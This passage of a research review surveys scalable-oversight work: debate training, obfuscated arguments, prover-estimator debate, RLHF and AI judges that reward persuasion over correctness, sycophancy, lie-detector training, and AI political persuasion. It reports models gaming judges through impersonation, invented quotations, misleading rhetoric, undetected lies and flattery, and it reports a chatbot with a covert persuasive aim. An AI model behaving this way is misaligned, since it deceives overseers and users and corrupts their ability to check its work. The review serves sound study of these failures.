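Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In those cases, the judge also tried to verify the critic's objection. The gpt-oss judge mostly summarised the two sides' arguments and stopped checking for itself. The study tested only five pairs of models, too few to separate the effects of these two conditions from that of general ability. A simpler prompt also halved the larger Qwen pair's gain to 7.3 points.

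Most of the benefit came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of argument changed few verdicts. On problems like these, debate seems to work mainly as a second opinion, whereas in Irving and colleagues' theory, long debates let a weak judge settle very hard questions. A follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, warns that machine-made answer keys in several benchmarks were often wrong, which can make a correct judge look mistaken.

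### Training models to debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, but researchers have only recently tested it by training capable models. The usual danger in training is reward hacking, where a model learns to get high scores from its judge without doing the task better.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the debate version, the model played both Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who criticised the solution. Alice's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that accepted her answer, and Bob's was the share that rejected it. The judge never saw the correct answers.

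Without Bob, Alice learned to cheat by impersonating the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such text. Her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even as her rewards kept rising. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and Alice's peak without Bob. The lasting accuracy matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so can't tell when to stop training.

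In the same experiments, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train Bob, the critic, in two ways. He learned to classify solutions well when they rewarded him for correct classifications, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Bob therefore learned to recognise the truth much more easily than to argue for it. This is evidence against the central assumption of debate, at least with a judge that may have been stubborn or erratic.

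In *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, a 2026 experiment on easier problems, training made the critic misleading. It learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the version with more turns, it agreed that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in its final message, when the proposer could no longer reply. The weak judge, Llama 3.1 8B, rejected more and more correct solutions. Even so, the proposer's solutions kept improving, perhaps because the judge was still more likely to accept a correct solution than an incorrect one.

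Debate can therefore produce better answers while the judge's verdicts get worse. That may be acceptable if people only see the answers, but debate would then be a poor way to train a critic that people will rely on. The researchers also report only one random seed for each version, so chance may explain some of the differences.

It isn't clear how much the contest itself contributes. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* simulated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting those that did best with a judge. On some coding and formal proof problems, selecting the proposer's most convincing solutions lowered accuracy without a critic, and adding a critic reversed this. Selecting the most effective critiques as well made no clear difference, but with only 28 questions, the study could have missed a small effect. But Kenton and colleagues found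 in preliminary tests that a critic that didn't train alongside the proposer gave no benefit.

### Judges who reward volume or confidence

AI persuaders seem to owe much of their success to making many claims. Both sides in a debate can do this, so it would favour the dishonest side only if false claims are quicker to make than to refute. They often are, since a debater can invent a statistic in one sentence and the opponent may need several to show that it has no source.

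In debate training by Kenton and colleagues, the judge preferred longer arguments. Without a word limit, the critic, Bob, wrote much longer critiques and won on almost every problem, whether or not Alice's solution was correct. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob also invented quotations from Alice's solution and put his accusations in bold type and capitals. The researchers think debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

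Limiting each critique to 50 to 150 words stopped Bob from dominating. Length limits remove the advantage of writing more, but they also make a subtle error harder to explain. Letting Alice reply to Bob made the weakened judge more accurate, although she too began to use capital letters and accusations.

Software can also verify quotations. In the experiments with hidden stories, it marked a debater's quotation as genuine only if the words appeared in the text. The same check would have caught Bob's invented quotations. It doesn't catch a quotation taken out of context, but the opponent can quote the surrounding passage. Checking quotations works only when the dispute is about a text that both sides accept. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes an experiment with honest and dishonest debaters in which, as its title indicates, limited checking could be worse than none.

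Cross-examination deals with debaters who change their story. A dishonest debater can use a vague term and settle on a meaning only after hearing the objection. The opponent can counter this by questioning a copy of the debater that has seen only the earlier part of the debate. If the copy defines the term differently, the judge can see the inconsistency. This is easier with AI than with people because a developer can restore a model to its exact earlier state.

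The rules for choosing a winner can also discourage debaters from making many claims. Irving and colleagues want a debater to lose if the opponent refutes any one of its points, so each extra claim gives the opponent another chance to win. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 60% with 10 claims and 15% with 37, the number an AI persuader typically made in a conversation. But the judge has to apply the rule, and Irving and colleagues expect that people may find it unnatural to ignore a debater's convincing points because a minor one was false.

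### Flaws that nobody can find

All these safeguards assume that the honest debater can identify the lie. But Barnes and Christiano ran debates with human debaters and judges, and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with an argument of 100 steps, one of which is wrong. Bob knows that the conclusion is false, but neither he nor Alice knows which step is wrong. The judge has time to check only one. If Bob picks a step at random, he will miss the flaw and lose 99% of the time.

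The judge could instead believe Bob when he says that there must be a mistake somewhere. But then Bob could defeat any long argument, even a sound one, by saying the same thing. So the judge has to either accept many bad arguments or reject many good ones.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses prime numbers to illustrate the problem. A quick test can show that a large number isn't prime without revealing what divides it. Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is actually the product of two large primes. She splits her claim into 100 smaller ones, each stating that no divisor lies in one part of the range from 2 to the number's square root. Exactly one of these is false, but finding it would require factoring the number, and no efficient method for doing that on ordinary computers is known. Bob could run the quick test in front of the judge here, but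 in other cases he may know that a conclusion is false from patterns learned in training, which the judge can't inspect.

Greater persuasive skill doesn't obviously solve this problem, because the honest side lacks the information it needs to win. More capable debaters may find more flaws, but they can also make longer and more complicated arguments.

### Prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, now gives each one a probability of being true instead of having to point to the false one. Alice then chooses a claim whose estimate she thinks is wrong, and they repeat the process on that claim until they reach one the judge can check. Bob does well if his estimates are accurate, and Alice if she can show that they aren't.

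In the 100-step example, Bob can give every step a 99% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being sound (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times). This lets him express serious doubt about the conclusion without finding the flaw. Alice can't exploit his estimates because she doesn't know where the flaw is either. If she picks a sound step, his estimate is off by only one percentage point. If she hides the error in the same way at the next level, his estimate is off by at most 1 in 10,000.

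The method relies on computational indistinguishability, which here means that no feasible calculation would let Alice distinguish Bob's estimates from perfectly informed ones. She could beat him only if she knew something about the individual steps that he could not work out.

However, Bob would be equally doubtful about a sound 100-step argument that he couldn't check, so an honest Alice would lose. The guarantee for honest debaters therefore assumes that they can find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. An argument with several independent lines of evidence may be stable, but a long argument in which every step must be correct usually isn't. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. The theory also assumes that the argument breaks down into claims the judge can check within a manageable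 number of rounds, and that training teaches Bob to respond well to Alice's strategy.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter model to play the game on questions about long stories, with a stronger model checking the final claims. The players exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed no useful information, rather than learning to argue honestly. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the strategies that theory favours and those that training finds. A model that small may also be unable to break down an argument properly, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether frontier models would fail too.

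UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* treats obfuscated arguments as one of several open problems. Its case for using debate to train very capable AI also requires good human input and a guarantee that training explores enough different behaviours to find the honest ones.

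## Training and evaluating AI when the judge can be persuaded

In debate, the judge hears an opponent's objections. In most training, the judge sees only the model's answer and has to decide how good it is. If wrong answers can win the judge's approval, the model may learn to make them more convincing.

### How training on approval rewards persuasion

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgments. The main model then answers new questions, and training reinforces the answers the reward model scores highly. In a newer version, an AI judge replaces the people. Either way, the reward depends on whether an answer looks right to the judge.

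Some arithmetic shows why this can teach persuasion without anyone asking for it:

approval rate = *a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *f*

Suppose the model is right 60% of the time (*a* = 0.6), and the judge accepts 90% of its right answers (*t* = 0.9) and 30% of its wrong ones (*f* = 0.3). The judge then approves *at* + (1 − *a*)*f* = 66% of all answers. The model could raise this to 78% by becoming right 80% of the time, or by getting the judge to accept 60% of its wrong answers without becoming more accurate. Training rewards both changes equally, so the result depends on which is easier to learn.

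### Human judges: an influential experiment and its critics

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with human judges. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the story questions, they used one reward model trained for the task and another trained on general human preferences. They rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on such tests.

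They then paid 35 people to judge the story answers and 10 computing and engineering students to judge the programs. The first group could consult the story and had three minutes per answer, while the students had ten minutes per program. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but afterward the judges approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

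| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Before training, the story model's arguments for wrong answers were often irrelevant or contradicted themselves. Afterwards, they were more consistent and cited invented statistics or quoted selectively. The wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the judges wrote.

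In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll dispute how much this shows about normal training. They found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model saw none of the story, so it couldn't have recognised a right answer. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

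When they repeated the training with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign of the model exploiting the reward. But the exploitation also disappeared when they trained the newer model on the cut stories, so the missing text may not fully explain the original result. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests on people. Wen, the original study's lead author, told them that limiting the information was intentional.

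The human results still show that a model trained on approval can get better at misleading people who have the evidence in front of them. But they are weak evidence of how often this happens when the reward model can recognise correct answers. The critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say it has had this effect in released products.

### Flattery in released models

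The best-known example in a released product is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes this case alongside earlier research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), sycophancy often gets worse after preference training, which is meant to improve models' behavior.

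Sycophancy is evidence that human approval can reward something other than accuracy even in ordinary training, which doesn't have the flaws of Wen and colleagues' set-up. But sycophancy isn't always manipulation, since a model may agree with someone who is right.

The effect can be stronger when persuasion is the stated goal. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding a model only for changing beliefs, whether by fair or unfair means, substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication. Adding guidance on strategy, a better starting model and a reward that also depended on how the model persuaded could make it both better behaved and more persuasive.

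### AI judges under pressure from training

AI judges make the problem easier to study because researchers can use questions with known answers and hide those answers from the judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model, Qwen3 4B, answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers. Training on those judgments raised the share of its answers that it approved from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When training rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose slightly and the judge did not become more lenient.

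The model's accuracy was so low because Zhou had prevented it from writing out its reasoning. It therefore gave many wrong answers, which training could make more convincing. The gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so a model that is usually right can gain less approval from wrong answers. When the model could write out its reasoning, it started at 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was only about 9 points.

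Judges that were not used in training also accepted more of the wrong answers. The share accepted by the larger Qwen3 14B rose from 57% to 77%. Zhou also tried accepting an answer only if judges from three different model families agreed, but the share of wrong answers accepted still rose from 44% to 55%. Using several judges helps less when they tend to accept the same mistakes.

Training a model against a judge can also make the judge less careful. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments without a critic, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 as the model learned to exploit it. The judge was not learning, so the model's solutions must have caused the change.

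### Whether stronger judges are harder to fool

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on mathematics problems with judges of different sizes. At the start, Wang set each judge to accept 80% of correct answers. The table shows the results for the smaller model, which had half a billion parameters.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted late in training |
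|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 43% | 99% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 27% | 89% |

Within each family, the larger judge did better both at the start and under pressure. But the training made every judge much worse, and the three largest differed widely despite being similar in size. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to end up less deeply fooled (correlation −0.69).

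If a judge's resistance to persuasion depends on its own ability, better judges should help even when the models they judge are improving just as fast, but if it depends on the capability gap between judge and model, the judge has to keep up. In two comparisons that Wang planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead over its model was fooled sooner, which suggests that the size of the lead isn't the only factor. But 12 combinations of model and judge were too few to separate the two explanations. Nearly all the judges were also at least as large as the model, so the experiment provides little evidence about a judge that is much weaker than the model it supervises.

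Judges that reason before scoring can fail in a different way. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b, on general requests with no single right answer. Models trained with judges that scored answers immediately eventually received lower scores from the stronger judge, even as their scores from the training judge approached the maximum. Larger judges delayed this decline but did not prevent it.

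With judges that reasoned first, the stronger judge's scores also kept rising. But when the researchers read 100 of one model's answers, they found that it was consistently misleading the judge rather than doing the task well. It had learned this from a judge with 4 billion parameters, and the same tactics also worked on much larger judges. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that used GPT-4.1 as the judge. Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%, so a developer who relied on the benchmark would have concluded that a small model was better than a frontier one.

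After training, the two kinds of judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b to a similar degree on fixed tests of existing answers, but they led to very different models. These tests measure how well a judge handles answers that nobody has optimised to fool it.

Changing the judge's procedure can help more than using a larger judge. Zhou's judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before assessing the model's. Seeing the model's answer first had apparently influenced the judge's calculation. But this remedy requires a judge that can solve the problem. In Zhou's test, the judge could solve most of the problems that the model, which wasn't allowed to reason, had got wrong. Scalable oversight has to work when the model can solve problems that the judge can't.

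### Length, rhetoric and confidence

The experiments above show that training can find a judge's weaknesses, but they don't show exactly what those weaknesses are. The cleanest way to find out is to change how an answer is presented while keeping its content the same.

In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the question "Are you sure?" made models change their answers in 4% to 11% of cases, although it adds no information. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) tested fuller objections and found that those with more reasoning were more persuasive, whether or not the reasoning was correct. Casually assertive objections persuaded models the most, and changed their answers both for better and for worse.

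However, models were more likely to accept objections that an independent AI judge had rated highly, and more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one. *Challenging the Evaluator* recommends presenting the disagreement to the model as an evaluation task in a new session, because models are more likely to give in when a user contradicts them.

AI judges often give longer answers higher scores. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) measured this in a 4-billion-parameter judge scoring moral arguments. Among answers to the same question, those one standard deviation longer scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher. Some of the longer answers may have been better, so bias may not explain the whole difference. A length penalty removed the effect, but the trained model's answers still grew longer, partly because the wording that the judge rewarded tended to appear in longer answers.

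When the same judge read arguments written by people, its overall verdict agreed most often with its rating of their rhetoric, although that rating was the worst predictor of what human readers preferred. On the trained model's answers, its verdict agreed with the rhetoric rating least often. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will learn to exploit a bias that the judge showed on other texts.

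There is less evidence on authoritative language. Kenton and colleagues found it in wrong solutions that earned high rewards, but those solutions also contained other tricks, so its separate effect is unclear.

### What a model can write, recognise and explain

A judge who can't find an error might still recognise it once someone points it out. Whether a model can provide that help depends on how well it can explain the flaws in its own answers. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, proposed comparing three abilities:

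- generation, which is writing an answer
- discrimination, which is telling whether an answer has a flaw
- critique, which is describing the flaw so that a person can understand it

Suppose a model writes 100 flawed summaries. It can identify 70 as flawed but can explain what is wrong with only 50 of those. The gap between discrimination and critique is the other 20, where the model's critiques leave out information that would help a human judge.

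These comparisons are directly relevant to whether persuasion outpaces detection, because the same model writes the answers and looks for their flaws. Researchers can examine whether each increase in the model's size does more to make those flaws harder to find or to improve the model's ability to find them.

Saunders and colleagues trained models of five sizes to summarise particular aspects of stories and articles, and to criticise the summaries. People found it harder to fault the larger models' summaries. Even among summaries in which people had found a flaw, those by larger models were harder for a model to criticise. But as models got larger, their skill at criticism grew faster than the difficulty of criticising their summaries, so larger models more often produced helpful criticisms of their own flawed summaries.

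Larger models got better at both recognising flaws and explaining them, but the gap between the two did not clearly narrow, and the models could apparently still detect problems that they didn't describe. The trends were also less consistent on artificial tasks such as addition and alphabetising words, and the researchers saw no strong reason to think that the improvement in critique was a general law.

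These models were trained to imitate people, with no reward for winning approval. Such a reward could make their answers harder to fault without improving their critiques. The gap between recognising flaws and explaining them may persist in newer models, since the critic in Kenton and colleagues' debate experiments learned to classify solutions much more easily than to convince the judge.

### Critics that help people find errors

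Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the critiques helped people find subtle flaws that writers had deliberately put in some summaries. Readers found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with eight critiques by a model. They spent about as long on the task either way.

A list of criticisms could also make people see flaws that aren't there, so the writers of the misleading summaries checked whether each of the readers' criticisms was valid. They accepted 73% of the criticisms readers made on their own and 71% of those made with help. Readers with help therefore made more valid criticisms without becoming noticeably less accurate, though they also made more invalid ones.

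OpenAI later trained models, called critics, to review computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) found that evaluators preferred the critics' reviews to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors. The critics also caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. They found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training answers that people had rated "flawless". Most of those answers weren't code, so the critics' skill extended beyond the task they were trained on.

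The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false reports. This is better than the results of many experiments on assisted detection, possibly because a programmer can check the line in question to see whether the bug is real.

But McAleese and colleagues trained their critics with human feedback too, so the training rewarded criticisms that sounded convincing. In the 2026 debate experiments, some critics trained to win a judge's approval learned to condemn every solution, and others invented quotations despite a word limit. A critic can help a judge only if its training penalises false alarms, and that requires someone or something that can recognise them.

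### Training with a lie detector

Developers could also use a lie detector during training to decide which replies to inspect more closely, but the model might then learn to tell lies that the detector misses.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested which of these happens. They built a dataset of 65,000 situations, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. In one, a company's records show that its app recommended unsuitable content to children. When the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, the truthful reply describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

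The researchers used 5% of the examples to train a probe to detect lies, then used the probe to help label the rest. Replies it flagged went to a simulated expert, who usually preferred the truth. The others went to a simulated cheap labeller, who usually preferred a lie. The rewards were 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for a truthful reply and −1 for a detected lie.

If the detector catches a share *t* of lies, a lie chosen at random earns on average:

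2 × (1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*

This is less than the reward for the truth once *t* is above one third. But catching half of all lies wasn't enough to make the model honest, because it didn't choose its lies at random. When the detector caught less than about 70% of the lies in the dataset, Llama 3.1 8B learned to lie in over 85% of its replies, and the detector missed nearly all of those lies. When the detector caught 95%, the model lied in only 8% of its replies.

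Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector with a true positive rate above 90%, though the exact threshold probably depends on the data. How much the model could experiment during training also made a difference. In the results above, the model tried out its own replies and learned which ones earned a high reward. When it learned only from fixed pairs of replies, it lied less than 25% of the time at realistic levels of detection. Lying also depended on the penalty for drifting away from the model's original behaviour, which was fairly honest. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, but with a weak one, about 90% of replies were undetected lies.

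### How model size changes the result

Larger models might make such training safer, because their internal activity tends to be easier for a probe to read, or more dangerous, because they may need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected. Cundy and Gleave saw no clear trend with model size between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* extended the experiment to models with up to 405 billion parameters. With a detector that caught 99% of the lies in the dataset, the share of replies that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The final test counted a lie as detected only if the detector was extremely confident, so the detector used in training would probably have caught some of that 14%. The trend was reliable for Llama when the detector caught at least 80% of lies. Qwen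 models showed a similar but noisier trend, with no significant improvement when the detector caught 70% or less.

Better detection explains only part of this, because the detectors were already very accurate at every model size. The larger models were also more honest before reinforcement learning began, and the penalty kept them close to that starting point. But when the detector caught 80% of lies or less, the larger reward models were better at learning the cheap labeller's preference for undetected lies, so the incentive to deceive grew with size even though the overall result improved.

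False alarms may be the main practical obstacle. When the researchers trained the detector on a different dataset from the one used for the main training, it flagged more than 30% of Qwen models' truthful replies while catching 90% of their lies. Each false alarm either takes up an expert's time or, in a version that rejects every flagged reply without expert review, penalizes the model for telling the truth. That version did not significantly increase deception in these tests, but they only compared truthful replies with lies. Ordinary training data also includes comparisons between honest replies of different quality, where false alarms could do more harm.

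These experiments also covered only lies that contradicted something in the conversation. A model that learns to seem right may make errors that aren't deliberate, and a lie detector could miss them. Wen and colleagues tested a probe that had identified deliberately flawed programs almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99, but it did little better than chance on the models they had trained for approval.

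## AI persuasion in elections, online discussion and fraud

People who judge AI answers or take part in persuasion experiments read what the AI writes because someone pays them to. Voters have no such reason. To change an election, an AI's message has to reach people and hold their attention through a fairly long exchange. Any change of mind then has to last until polling day and affect how they vote. The effect on the whole electorate is roughly a product:

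overall effect = share of voters who engage × change among those who engage × share of the change that lasts

A very persuasive AI raises only the second number. The evidence for that number is strong, but it is much weaker for the other two.

### Experiments during real election campaigns

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before three national elections. In the US experiment, 2,306 people said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024, then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for one of the two. The chatbot had instructions to be respectful and stick to facts. Participants knew that it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia press release, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

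The chatbots slightly strengthened the views of people who already supported the candidate and had more effect on opponents. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, gives these figures for opponents, on a 100-point scale:

| Election | Participants | Movement towards the chatbot's candidate |
|---|---|---|
| US, chatbot for Harris | 2,306 (both US groups) | 3.9 points |
| US, chatbot for Trump | 2,306 (both US groups) | 1.5 points |
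| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | about 10 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | about 10 points |

The 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of advertisements that researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 US campaigns. The effects in the US were probably smaller because most Americans already had firm opinions of Trump and Harris. Consistent with that explanation, the effect reached double digits in a further experiment where chatbots argued about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, a subject few people had thought much about.

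Here too, the chatbots persuaded people mostly by presenting facts, and they became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using any. Most of their claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in the models' knowledge. A campaign could therefore spread falsehoods unintentionally.

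About a third of the effect remained after a month, which would be a little over one point for Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot. The US experiment took place two months before the election. Ballots are secret, so the researchers measured preferences and intentions rather than votes. AI did raise more money than professional canvassers in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but Linch doubts that this carries over to decisions that demand more of people.

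Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. As in the other experiments, though, the participants had agreed to take part.

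### Getting voters into a conversation

Several campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections tried persuasive chatbots on people who had not volunteered to take part. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes systems that text voters, reply using material the campaign has approved, and can hold thousands of conversations a day. Some only record what voters care about, while others try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used one of these systems.

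Few voters wanted to talk. Tadepalli reports that in one campaign only 1.7% of the voters who received such texts replied, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. In *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a commentary on a feature in the journal *Science*, the Chinese outlet 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) similarly reports that only 73 of 8,000 people (about 0.9%) were willing to discuss politics with an AI.

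Suppose a campaign texts 1,000,000 voters and 1.7% of them, or 17,000, reply. If the chatbot wins over one in ten of those who reply, the campaign gains 1,700 supporters. If a third of them still support it a month later, about 570 remain, or 0.06% of the people it texted. Doubling the AI's persuasiveness would raise that to 0.11%. The campaign would gain much more by getting a tenth of voters to reply, even with the same chatbot. These figures may be too high, because people who answer a campaign's texts are probably friendlier to it than the rest.

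The difficulty of reaching people also reduces AI's cost advantage. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compares chatbots with ordinary campaigning on two steps of persuasion: receiving a message and accepting it. Its estimates, as reported in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), are $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for AI and $100 for traditional methods. A saving of a quarter to a half is useful to a campaign but not revolutionary. Generating the text costs almost nothing, so most of the money presumably goes on finding people who will read it.

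Campaigns could avoid this problem by influencing the chatbots that voters already use. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) reports that campaigns are learning to shape what chatbots tell people about candidates. Jordan Haines of Run for Something, which supports liberal-leaning candidates, thinks that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over this, though he has some interest in saying so because his team has built a tool for it. Even so, someone who asks a chatbot about a candidate is already paying attention, and may not suspect that the candidate's campaign has influenced the answer.

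### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

An everyday chatbot with a hidden political aim could try to influence many people over a long period. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested such a chatbot in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a study of 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used the same chatbot without the hidden aim. A third group also used the chatbot without the hidden aim, then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

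The covert chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks, and the open conversation by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts are equivalent to changes of 1 and 21 percentage points in the share of people choosing an answer.

The covert chatbot's small effect could mean that users heard few of its arguments, or that they heard plenty and weren't convinced, so the result doesn't show that hiding an AI's aim weakens its arguments. The open conversation was entirely about the policy, whereas the covert chatbot had to wait for a chance to bring it up, and most people don't often discuss economic policy with a chatbot. A chatbot that steered conversations towards the topic might have had more effect, but users would also have had more chance to notice.

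Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This argument is convincing for campaigns but less reassuring about the companies that run popular chatbots, because a small effect on many people can exceed a large effect on a few. If only 1.7% of people accept an open conversation, a shift of 21 percentage points among them amounts to about 0.4 points across the population. A covert shift of 1 point among a chatbot's users would have a larger overall effect if more than about a third of the population used it. 虎嗅网 makes a similar point about a single AI through which people search, shop and follow politics, but warns that people have often exaggerated the effects of new media.

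The calculation assumes the 1-point estimate is accurate. If the groups were of similar size, each had roughly 1,000 people, and chance can easily produce a 1-point difference between groups of that size. Only the company itself, or someone who had secretly altered its model, could run such a campaign on that scale, and it would cover a single policy.

### The dispute over real-world effect

Tadepalli argues that persuasive AI has had no visible effect on politics or social media. Campaigns in the midterms spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with Republicans accounting for about 90% of the spending. If the advertisements had worked, he reasons, polls should have partly missed a late swing to the Republicans. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He considers experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their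 attention, may not hold strong views and treat the AI as a trustworthy source.

The polling argument is the weakest part of his case. An advertisement that changed someone's mind in September would also have affected the October polls, so it would not have caused a polling error. Turnout and faulty samples also cause polling errors. If AI had gained the Republicans one point, nobody could have detected it in polls that were off by four points in the other direction. The midterms are evidence against a large one-sided effect, but they mostly tested advertisements, while the experiments that found AI ahead of human experts used conversations. The 1.7% reply rate is better evidence because it measures one of the steps directly.

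Simon reaches a similar conclusion. He accepts that AI can persuade people in a conversation but considers that the easy part. It is harder to get someone's attention, and harder still to change a view they already hold. He expects these difficulties to limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future, including its good uses, such as talking people out of conspiracy theories.

Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, uses a broader definition of persuasion that includes building relationships, attracting attention and leading movements. By that definition, he places current AI systems between an average person and an average professional. He gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, which he considers contrived.

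In a later essay, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch also argues that if AI were as good as professionals at much of the work of persuading people, industries that depend on persuasion should be adopting it as quickly as software companies have. As far as he can tell, they are adopting it no faster than other office-based industries. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on catching anyone using AI covertly, and sales departments have good reason to check whether their own chatbots sell more. However, companies may hold back even if AI is persuasive, either for legal reasons or because customers dislike talking to machines.

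In the same essay, Linch argues that the danger is still serious because AI could soon be much better at persuasion than the best humans. His examples are an AI substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, not one with irresistible arguments or anything like hypnosis. He thinks such skill would be important in many of the most likely ways for AI to take power from people. It could also do harm without a takeover, by spreading false beliefs or locking in people's values before they had thought them through. Since writing the essay, he has come to think superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research.

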